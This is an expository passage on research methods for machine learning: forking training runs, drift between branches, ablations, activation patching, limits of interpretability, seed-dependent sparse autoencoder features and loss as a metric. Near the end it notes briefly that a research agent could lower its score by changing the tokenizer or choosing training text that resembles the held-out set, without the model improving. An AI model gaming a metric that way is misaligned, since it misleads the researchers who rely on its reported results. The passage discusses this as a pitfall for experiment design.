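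Surgeons who test an operation on animals have the same problem, because the anaesthetic and incision themselves affect the animal. They therefore give the control animals a sham operation, which includes the anaesthetic and incision but not the procedure being tested. The equivalent for a fork is an extra branch that gets a similar disturbance without the change being tested.

### When the outcome settles

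In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used forks to find when in training chance stops affecting the outcome. They trained an image classifier for *k* steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They repeated this for many values of *k*.

Comparing the accuracy of the finished copies would have revealed little, since very different networks can be equally accurate. Frankle and colleagues blended the copies' weights instead. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two sets of weights and *E* is the percentage of images that a network gets wrong, the blended network has an error of

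*E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂),

where α runs from 0 to 1. They calculated this for 30 values of α. The barrier is the highest error along the way minus the average error of the two copies.

Suppose both copies get 8% of the images wrong. If every blend also gets 8% wrong, the barrier is zero, and the copies lie in the same region of good solutions. If the halfway blend gets 90% wrong, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, the barrier is 82 percentage points. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of methods for combining trained models, presents the barrier as a measure of how much the outcome of training depends on chance.

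Frankle and colleagues treated the outcome as settled once the barrier, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data order, fell below 2 points. When they copied the networks before any training, the outcome was already settled only for the smallest one, which reads handwritten digits. For the others, the blends did no better than guessing. The outcome settled after 1.5% and 3% of training for two networks trained on small images, and after 16% and 20% for two larger ones trained on photographs.

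Copies made later have less time to move apart, which might account for the result. To check this, the team trained the copies of the two small-image networks for the full number of steps regardless of *k*, and the results were indistinguishable. However, one of the larger networks settled only when errors were measured on test images. On its training images, the barrier stayed too high at every point the team tried.

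### How far branches drift

In Frankle and colleagues' forks, randomness kept affecting both copies until the end of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a single disturbance. They copied a network partway through training, added a small amount of noise to one copy's weights, and then trained both deterministically on the same data in the same order. This is the sham operation described above.

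Near the start of training, changing a single weight produced a large barrier between the finished copies. The network was already much more stable after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as it would in a textbook chaotic system. The example in the section on exact reruns, where a difference doubles every ten steps, is therefore too simple for a whole run. Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the copies had learned the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Rearranging the neurons to match did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies compute different functions.

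The amount of drift depends on the training recipe, so researchers can't measure it once and reuse the figure for every later experiment. Larger batches, a slower increase in step size at the start of training, and a wider network with fewer layers all reduced drift. The Adam optimizer and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, increased it.

A later checkpoint is not always more stable either, especially if the task changes at the fork. The team took checkpoints of the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps and trained them further on several language tasks. On two of these tasks, the branches from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers.

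*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures drift in the predictions of small language models that read text one byte at a time. Each branch resumed from the saved weights and optimizer state and read the same remaining text in a different order. The disagreement between two models is their average loss minus the loss of a joint prediction made by averaging their log probabilities, so it is zero for identical models. The table gives the disagreement between two branches as a share of the disagreement between two separately trained models.

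| Training shared before the fork | Model with 0.8 million weights | Model with 170 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 104% | 91% |
| 2.5% | 97% | 83% |
| 12.5% | 72% | 69% |
| 62.5% | 28% | 38% |

The 104% is a reminder that these figures are noisy, since each model size had only one parent run and one separately trained model for comparison. Across the five larger sizes, the share of disagreement lost was roughly

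0.857 × (*b*/*T*)^0.445,

where *b*/*T* is the fraction of training before the fork. By this formula, branches that split halfway through lose 63% of the disagreement and keep 37%. The formula can't hold all the way to the end, because it leaves 14% of the disagreement between branches that have no training after the fork and must be identical.

These results need not contradict the finding by Frankle and colleagues that the outcome settled after a few percent of training. They measured whether two networks lie in the same region, and networks in the same region can still give different answers to individual questions. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues forked after 62.5% of training, the final weights of parent and branch had a correlation of at least 0.94, yet 25% to 38% of the usual disagreement remained, depending on model size.

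The average loss is much less sensitive to drift. For a model with 2.8 million weights, it was 1.5421 bits per byte for both a late-branching pair and a separately trained pair, although the separately trained models disagreed with each other roughly four times as much. A fork can therefore detect small effects on the loss, but it is much less reliable for detecting effects on particular answers or behaviours.

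### Changing the pronouns and changing the gradient

Biderman and colleagues (2023) published *Pythia*, a family of language models, with checkpoints from throughout their training. In one experiment, they resumed training from a late checkpoint on the same text, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias than the originals on a test of stereotypes. Psychologists cannot run this kind of experiment on a child, because they cannot return the child to an earlier state and change only the pronouns in what the child reads next.

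The experiment measures the effect of altering text near the end of training, after the models had already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. The same change at the beginning might have had a larger effect, or a smaller one because later training could have overwritten it. A single edit can also change several things at once. Replacing "he" with "she" in a story about a man called John changes how often each pronoun appears and also makes the story inconsistent. Training another branch on text that replaces an unrelated word just as often and just as awkwardly would help separate the two effects.

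Drift is a smaller problem this late in training, but it remains. If Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' formula holds that far, branches with 10% of the training left would keep about 18% of the usual disagreement. A small shift in a bias score could be chance, but shifts in the same direction at several model sizes would be harder to attribute to chance.

*Same Loss, Different Gradients* (Peng, Peng et al., 2026) studies an image classifier whose loss contains Bessel functions, which are difficult to calculate. The classifier's program approximates them separately for the loss and for the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update each weight. The gradient therefore does not exactly match the reported loss.

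The team forked the training twice, from random starting weights and from a checkpoint after 1,000 steps. In each fork, one branch kept the original gradient rule and the other used the true gradient of the reported loss. Both branches started with the same weights and optimizer state and received the same images. At 43 points in each fork, the team also applied both rules to the same model. The losses always agreed to the last bit, while the gradients differed by about one part in a thousand. After another 1,000 steps, the branches' weights were far apart.

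The comparison on one model needs no repeats, because there has been no time for drift. It proves that the two rules give different gradients for the same loss, a difference that could not be seen in the loss at that moment. The separation of the weights is weaker evidence. Kwok and colleagues found that disturbing one weight near the start can separate two runs, so random errors of one part in a thousand could have caused this separation too. A third branch with random errors of that size would show how much of the separation is specific to the faulty rule.

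Peng and colleagues also trained complete models with each rule, three times per dataset, with matching starting weights. On three versions of a ten-class dataset, the corrected rule improved accuracy by 0.08, 0.28 and 0.85 points. On three versions of a hundred-class dataset, it lowered accuracy by 0.25, 0.39 and 0.85 points. The average change is close to zero. Judging by the published standard deviations, the two differences of 0.85 are about three and five standard errors, though standard errors from three runs are unreliable. The correction may therefore really help on one dataset and hurt on the other.

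### How many branches to run

Because of drift, a researcher can't tell the effect of a change from luck by comparing a single pair of branches. She has to run several pairs and average the differences. If the software is deterministic, she also has to vary something between the pairs, such as the order of the remaining data.

Suppose she wants to detect a gain of one point on a test where scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2. With separate runs, she needs 23 runs of each version. If she forks a run halfway through, and the variance of the scores falls by 63%, as the disagreement did, she needs 0.37 × 23, or about nine branches of each version. The 18 branches take half a run of compute each, and the shared first half takes another half, for a total of 9.5 runs instead of 46.

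The assumption about the variance is plausible, since both quantities grow with the square of small differences between models, but it needs checking for each test, which she can do by looking at how much her nine unchanged branches differ.

### Ablations and parts that depend on each other

Researchers perform ablations either by training a new model without a component or by switching off part of a finished model, which takes only seconds. In both cases, they measure the component's contribution by subtraction. If the story model's loss is 1.52 with the component and 1.55 without it, the component lowers the loss by 0.03, but this figure only applies as long as the other components stay the same.

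Suppose the program has two safeguards against training steps that are too large. Clipping limits the size of every step, and warm-up begins with small steps and gradually increases them. The losses are as follows:

| | With warm-up | Without warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| With clipping | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Without clipping | 1.52 | 1.80 |

Removing either safeguard alone does not raise the loss, because the other one does the same job, but removing both raises it by 0.28. A researcher who relied only on the two single ablations would wrongly conclude that both safeguards are useless. A research agent would make the same mistake if it tested each component once and then deleted every one whose removal had no effect. If it instead retested the remaining components after each deletion, it would keep the second safeguard.

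The opposite can happen when two parts only work together. Removing either one then eliminates the full 0.28 benefit, so their effects in an ablation table add up to 0.56, twice what they contribute together.

Testing every combination of *m* components takes 2^*m* configurations, which is more than a million for the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent kept. Testing the full version, then removing each change alone and each pair of changes, takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 runs. At five minutes per run, that is about 18 hours. This would find most pairs of safeguards like the two above, if the differences were large enough to see without repeating runs.

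In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found parts that stand in for each other in a real network, a language model with 51 million weights. The model had learned both to produce ordinary stories and to repeat a secret code word from earlier in the text. It has 128 attention heads, components that each select which earlier pieces of text to use. Xu identified four heads, all in the first layer, that selected the code word, and switched them off by setting their outputs to zero.

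| Heads switched off | Share of code words repeated correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| One of the four | 0.83, 0.81, 0.77 or 0.60 |
| All four | 0.15 |
| Four others in the same layer | 0.85 |

Removing the four heads one at a time causes losses that add up to 0.37, but removing them together causes a loss of 0.69. A researcher who looked only at single removals would have dismissed at least one of these heads and underestimated two others.

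### Settings that suit only the complete system

Even ablating a single component can mislead if the researcher keeps settings that she tuned with that component in place. The reduced version then has the same disadvantage as an under-tuned baseline.

In an experiment by Frankle and colleagues, the measured effect of removing most of a network depended on the learning-rate schedule. They trained an image classifier called VGG-16, removed the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again, repeating this until only 1.5% of the weights were left. With the standard settings, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, from 93.7% to 90.9%. With a long warm-up, it fell by only 0.2 points, from 93.4% to 93.2%. The warm-up made little difference to the full network, so someone tuning only that network would have had no reason to add it.

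The procedure may have removed different weights under the two schedules, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, how much removing weights hurt performance depended on the schedule as well as the network. As with baselines, a fair measurement requires tuning both versions, which most published ablations probably don't do.

### A control that varied

Switching off any part of a finished model may damage it, so researchers need to know whether the part they chose matters more than others. For comparison, Xu switches off the same number of heads in the same layers, using a random seed to choose them.

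Xu used this control on three larger language models, each of which uses about a billion weights at a time. He tested whether a model that had read random tokens A and B in sequence, then filler, then A again, would predict B. All three models did this poorly even when intact. Xu used a single seed for his random controls and later checked one set of them with eight more.

| Model | Accuracy when intact | Random heads off, original seed | Average of eight more seeds | Range of the eight |
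|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

The original control was typical for OLMo but not for Pythia, where it suggested that removing random heads makes the model nine times as accurate. The other eight Pythia seeds averaged only twice the intact accuracy and varied widely. Sampling error is only about 0.4 points with 2,000 test sequences, too small to explain this spread. Xu tried to find which removed heads had caused the original control's jump to 36%, but could not identify a consistent mechanism.

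He recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed adequate otherwise. Researchers who follow this rule can miss errors that don't produce a surprising result. Some random choices of heads in Pythia would probably have left the accuracy close to 4%, and a researcher who drew one of them would have stopped without learning how much the control varies. Since switching off heads needs no training, an agent can run dozens of random controls every time.

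### One point in one run

Xu's small model also shows how much an ablation on one trained model can mislead researchers about others. He trained it on the same task with the same program using six different seeds, and a different set of heads stood out each time. In one of the six models, switching off all 32 heads in the last two layers only lowered the score for recalling code words from 0.995 to 0.94. In another, switching off just four heads in those layers cut the score from 0.53 to 0.27.

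A fork has a similar limit. Premise 3 is true of the program, because the researcher can change one line and nothing else. But she then measures the effect of that change at only one point in one run. Even if smaller steps help the story model after step 20,000, they may hurt at step 1,000 or in a run with different starting weights. Running more branches from the same checkpoint makes her estimate more precise, but it doesn't show whether the effect holds at other steps or in other runs.

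She can widen the question by forking several runs. Suppose the true effect of the change varies between parent runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and branches from the same checkpoint vary with a standard deviation of 0.73, the value implied by the halfway fork above. If she forks *P* runs and trains *k* pairs from each, the variance of her average is

0.5²/*P* + 2 × 0.73²/(*Pk*).

Nine pairs from one run give a standard deviation of 0.61 points and use as much compute as 9.5 runs. Taking three pairs from each of three runs instead lowers the standard deviation to 0.45 points and uses as much compute as 10.5 runs. With a single parent run, the standard deviation would stay above 0.5 points no matter how many branches she added.

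## Full access to internals and what it leaves unexplained

Anyone who has a model's weights can interrupt its calculation at any point and read or change the numbers, which is how Xu could switch off any attention heads he chose. So Premise 4, that everything inside the system is open to reading, is literally true, but it is much harder to know what a number is for than to read it.

### Advantages over neuroscience

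Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons he finds artificial networks easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, a neuron is a unit that calculates one number from many others, and Olah can record every neuron while the network processes millions of images. If he forgot to record something, he can return to the same neurons, which haven't changed.

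A researcher studying an artificial network also knows all its connections, because the weights record the strength and sign of each one. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons in a brain connect, and even a finished map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.

Image networks also have fewer distinct neurons to study, because they often apply the same small detector at every position in the picture. Olah estimates that the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000. This advantage is smaller for language models. Llama 3 8B, fairly small by current standards, has about 460,000 neurons.

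Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect the whole head, an ear, or something that often appears in the background. Olah can start from a picture of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to make the neuron respond more strongly. Features appear in the finished picture because they raised the response, so a lone ear suggests that the neuron detects ears. The picture also depends somewhat on the constraints that keep it recognisable.

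Researchers can edit neurons just as easily. Olah cites researchers who removed trees from the pictures a network generated, and others who blinded a game-playing agent to one enemy without harming its other skills. A third team rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and put it back into the network. Different researchers can also study the same neuron. Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas neuroscientists lose access to an interesting neuron when the animal dies.

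His claim that there is no recording noise needs a small correction. As the section on exact reruns explained, the number of inputs a GPU processes together can change the rounding. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured the effects of the same interventions on three small language models under two computing setups, which differed in batch size among other things. The largest difference between the setups was 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. (Logits are the scores a model gives to the possible next pieces of text before converting them into probabilities.) These differences are small compared with the effects in the study, which were typically around four logits, but they could hide a weak interaction between two neurons.

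### Copying a value from one run to another

Switching off part of a model shows that the part matters, but not what it contributes. If a model can no longer complete "The Colosseum is in", it may have lost the location of the Colosseum, the fact that the sentence is about a place, or the ability to process English.

Activation patching narrows this down by replacing an internal value with the one the same model calculated for a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example with two landmarks:

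1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one internal value, such as the output of the sixth layer at the landmark's name, with the saved value from the Louvre run. Let the model calculate everything after that as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

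*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the answer by the difference between two logits, here the one for "Paris" minus the one for "Rome". Suppose the difference is +4 in the Louvre run, −4 in the Colosseum run and +2 in the patched run. A difference of −4 means that the model considers "Rome" about 55 times as likely as "Paris", and +2 means that it considers "Paris" about seven times as likely as "Rome". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, turns such figures into a share of the full effect:

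(patched − Colosseum) / (Louvre − Colosseum) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.

Copying this one value therefore produced 75% of the change that a different landmark would have. The researcher then repeats the third step for every layer and word, which takes 48 short runs and no training for a 12-layer model and a four-word prompt. To do the same with a brain, a neuroscientist would have to set neurons to exactly the activity they would have had if the animal had seen something else.

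The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Copying values from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts that track the language. The experiment can't detect any part that responds the same way to both prompts, however important it is.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a value from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether that value is enough to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original value is necessary. If either of two attention heads can supply the location, corrupting one changes nothing, as with the two safeguards in the previous section, but restoring either one repairs the answer. If both heads are necessary, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. An agent that always copies in the same direction will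 therefore miss some components. Heimersheim and Nanda also mention backup components that become active only when others fail. In one study, these made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the failed component appeared less than a third as important as it was.

### A microprocessor studied as a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) found that full access to a far simpler machine was not enough to understand it. The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early game console. Another team had photographed the 6502, reconstructed all its connections and written a simulator that gives the state of each of its 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, or about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Engineers know exactly how the processor works. It reads an instruction, decodes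 it, and moves or adds numbers held in a few small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover this design from recordings of the chip as it started three video games.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the effects of disabling a simulated chip's transistors one at a time as it ran three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others when disabled. Transistors implement simple general functions, such as adding two digits, which a particular game may or may not depend on, so a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is not dedicated to that game.

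Other methods were misleading in a similar way. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the recordings to six underlying patterns, some of these matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but identifying them doesn't explain how the processor computes. The recordings were already complete, so more data couldn't have helped.

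The experiment shows that these methods failed, not that the chip is beyond understanding. Jonas and Kording say that they applied the methods naively, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* similarly argues for analysing behaviour carefully as well as recording from neurons. Language model researchers can easily follow this advice, because they can write two prompts that differ in a single fact.

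Interpretability researchers have full access to a network's internals, but they have no circuit diagram to check their conclusions against. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare these researchers to a physicist who can see and move every particle but still cannot explain the weather. They say the whole field depends on the conjecture that a person could understand the algorithms inside these networks.

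One test of understanding that Jonas and Kording discuss is whether scientists can replace part of a system with a part they built. The rewritten part of the image network in Olah's essay seems to pass this test, so access sometimes leads to understanding. But it was only one part of one network, and of a kind that is comparatively easy to study.

### Several explanations of the same behaviour

An explanation of a network often consists of a circuit (a subset of the network's parts that produces some behaviour) and an account of what each part does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. It used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A program can calculate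 this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

Many circuits inside this network reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. When the team instead started from two rival algorithms, each matched the network perfectly in more than one place. Looser rules for matching make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. Its experiments achieved matches of over 80% even with untrained networks.

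Real language models are too large for a complete search, but Yavuz ran one on small groups of neurons. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons made little difference. Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons for each of a set of similar questions and tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group.

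These questions require two steps, such as finding the main character of *The Lion King* and then that character's enemy. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' values from a run on the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba". Copying all 12 was rarely necessary. In one of the three models, four were enough for the *Lion King* question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. So even if these 12 neurons do produce the answer, knowing that may not help much in identifying which neurons the model needs. Yavuz searched only neurons already picked for their influence, so there may be more alternatives outside the group.

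Another experiment by Yavuz shows that random controls can mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a small model's preference for the right capital city over a wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed for all of these questions, much like the transistors that every game needed.

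The choice of method matters at least as much as the choice of neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Published methods for finding circuits differ in how they disable connections, how they measure the effect, and in several other ways. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of these choices and described each resulting circuit in a standard form that states roughly where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves.

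Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. Some of the disagreement arose because some methods select much larger circuits than others, but even among circuits of equal size, the location alone differed in 27% of pairs. For random circuits of the same sizes, it differed in 38% of pairs, so the methods agree on location more often than chance would predict.

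These percentages apply to one small model and one task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and over half of the rest used the same measure of damage, so the percentages don't measure how often two real analysts would disagree. Still, the measure of damage affected the statements more than any other choice Mahale varied, and researchers have not agreed on which measure to use.

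Researchers dispute whether different circuits amount to different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation, which would make much of the difference between circuits superficial. Mahale checked for this and found that the circuits' functions had almost nothing in common.

Accuracy can't settle which circuit is right. Suppose a model's first choice always leads the second by at least 4 logits. If a circuit's logits all stay within 2 of the full model's, its first choice always matches the model's. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses this argument to prove that two circuits that share hardly any connections can give the same answers if their contributions are similar enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an ideal explanation is nevertheless unique, because it must match the model's internal values layer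 by layer as well as its answers. If they are right, stricter criteria would rule out many rival explanations, though nobody has an ideal explanation of a large model to compare them with.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that most methods for finding circuits average over all examples of a task and return a single circuit, so they can't reveal that a model handles some of the examples differently. An agent that runs such a method once will get one circuit even when the model uses several.

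### Features that depend on the seed

Single neurons are often poor units of explanation because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites the model's internal values as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

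where *h* is the list of internal values at one point in the model, each *d* is a feature, and most of the *z*'s are zero. A dictionary may have 16,384 features and use only 64 at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or percentages.

The autoencoder's training starts from a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in this seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features in one autoencoder had a close counterpart in the other. Features without a counterpart often had a clear meaning too, so each dictionary apparently missed many real patterns.

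Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reached a milder conclusion. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30%, because the model and dictionary were smaller and the matching rule was less strict. Most features reappeared in nearly all runs or in almost none. The stable features contributed much more to reconstructing the model's internal values and preserving its predictions than the unstable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

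Even the unstable features weren't simply noise, because across seeds they covered largely the same region of the space of internal values. They divided that region differently, as two maps of a town can use grids drawn at different angles. This difference matters when a researcher wants to name one feature as the cause of a behaviour, but hardly matters when she wants to know what information a layer contains.

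A good quality score doesn't guarantee stable features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with references trained on the internal values from 500 million pieces of text. Autoencoders trained on 5 million pieces reconstructed the model's values nearly as well as the references. But for one model, only 2% of their features closely matched the reference, rising to 29% with 50 million pieces. Other common tests gave no consistent ranking, and the autoencoders trained on less data often scored higher on how well a description of a feature predicts when it is active. An agent assigned to improve an autoencoder would therefore need to be told which measure of quality to use.

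### What a research agent can do with internals

Explanations that are incomplete or not unique can still be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people change it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way of dividing up a model's internal values, without assuming that the model uses them.

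Finding faults in a program may not require explaining the model. In the image classifier that Peng and colleagues studied this year, comparing the gradients exposed an error that did not show in the loss. A researcher can run a similar check on almost any program. Suppose the story model's loss on some batch is 1.52030 when one weight is raised by 0.001 and 1.51970 when it is lowered by 0.001. The loss then changes by about 0.0006/0.002 = 0.30 per unit of weight, so if the program computes a gradient of 0.15 for this weight, it contains a mistake.

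An agent could also have caught two errors from earlier sections this way. The published project never switched on its new method, so under deterministic software, a training step with the method supposedly enabled would have produced the same weights as a step without it. The contest program failed to apply the limit on how many preceding words the model could use, so changing a word beyond the limit would have altered a layer's output when it should have had no effect. Such tests take seconds, and an agent can run them before every experiment. A chemist has no comparable way to confirm that every step of a synthesis worked as intended.

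The agent knows the right answer to each of these checks beforehand, but it has no such answer for a question like "Why does this component help?" It can offer a circuit or a list of features, but the results on uniqueness suggest that a different seed or method would often have produced a different explanation. To guard against this, it can repeat the analysis with several seeds and methods and keep only the findings that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar when they built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. These dictionaries reconstructed the model's internal values nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries did.

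The amount of data is another limit. Gemma 2 2B produces 2,304 numbers for each piece of text at the point in the model that Ghosh and colleagues studied. For 500 million pieces, that comes to about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number, and about 60 terabytes for all 26 layers. The team therefore discarded the values soon after using them. An agent can't read this much data, so it has to work with summaries, and it can easily leave out what matters when choosing what to summarise.

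Much of the progress in automated research so far hasn't required understanding internals. The loop in Karpathy's program needs one number from each run, and the agent doesn't have to know why a change helped. An explanation would be more useful for predicting whether the change will also help a much larger model, since testing that directly is expensive. But explanations may not transfer well. In Yavuz's experiments, the effect of a group of neurons carried over to rephrasings of the same question but was much weaker for other questions to the same model.

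### Closed models

Outside researchers have none of this access to the most widely used commercial models. Companies that keep a model's weights private usually share only its text output, and sometimes the probabilities of a few candidate words. Outsiders can vary the prompts and study the answers, but they can't patch an internal value, calculate a gradient or resume training from a checkpoint.

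Nearly all the results above come from models with public weights, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Researchers at the companies that own GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet have also trained sparse autoencoders on those models, but anyone else who wants to know how many of the published features would still appear with a different random seed has to ask the company. Auditors are in much the same position under the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these work, but a second analyst can check a provider's account of a model's internals only if the provider grants access.

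Public weights allow patching and ablation, but studying how training produced a circuit also requires the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Pythia's developers released both, but most companies don't. A research agent at a company that trains large models can have all of these for the company's newest model, while an agent at a university has to use an open model, and its findings may not apply to closed ones.

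## Loss and other measures of success

An agent can keep a change that improved a score even if it can't explain why the change helped, so the score matters a great deal. According to premise 5, a machine can calculate such a score. A machine can plainly calculate the loss, but a low loss is seldom people's ultimate goal.

### Why loss suits an automated search

Nobody has to write out correct answers to measure the loss, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token, or piece of text, in the held-out set. The held-out set in *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, contains 18,523 documents, including books, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and program code, and every token in them is used to test a prediction.

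Averaging over so many predictions makes the measured loss precise. Suppose a model's losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Over a million tokens, the sampling error of the average is 3/√1,000,000 = 0.003 nats. The real error is somewhat larger because neighbouring tokens are related, but much of it is the same for two models tested on the same text. The 500-question test in the section on seed noise had a sampling error of 2.2 percentage points.

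The loss also reflects improvements too small to change any answer. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 0.20 to 0.21, its loss on that token falls by ln(0.21/0.20) ≈ 0.05, but its accuracy stays the same if another token is still more probable. An agent that makes many small changes can therefore get feedback from the loss even when accuracy doesn't change. However precisely the agent measures each model, the loss still varies between training runs with different random seeds.

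### Bits per byte

The average loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, but each one is harder. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers usually divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, where an English letter takes one byte.

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

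*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models predict many kinds of text, uses bits per byte to compare models when vocabularies differ. Bits per byte is the loss in nats per token divided by the average number of bytes per token and by ln 2 (about 0.693), which converts nats to bits. A model with a loss of 2.8 nats per token and 4 bytes per token scores 2.8/(0.693 × 4) ≈ 1.01 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 2.2 nats per token and 3 bytes per token scores 1.06, so it predicts the text less well despite its lower loss per token.

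Bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it as independent of the tokenizer, and many researchers agree. An untrained model assigns about the same probability to each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary, so its loss is about log₂ *V* bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises this loss but also makes tokens longer, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, about thirty times the improvement Karpathy's agent made in its overnight session.

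Trained models may not show a gap of that size. But an agent that is allowed to change the tokenizer could still lower its score without improving what the model has learned. Keeping the same tokenizer throughout the search prevents this.

### When a lower loss is not better

Losses on different texts are not comparable. A model of legal contracts may have a lower loss than the story model only because contracts repeat standard phrases. Testing both models on the same text removes this problem, but somebody still has to choose the text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two large collections of web and other text, C4 and RedPajama. At the same held-out loss, one collection gave better scores on a question-answering test when the loss was measured on web text, and the other did when it was measured on program code. An agent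 that can choose its training data can also easily lower the loss by picking text that resembles the held-out set.

A fixed time budget favours methods that learn quickly at first. Suppose method A's loss after *t* five-minute periods is 0.80 + 0.20/√*t*, and method B's is 0.70 + 0.32/√*t*. After five minutes, A's loss is 1.00 and B's is 1.02, so an agent that stops there rejects B. But B overtakes A after 7.2 minutes, and after 80 minutes B's loss is 0.78 and A's is 0.85.

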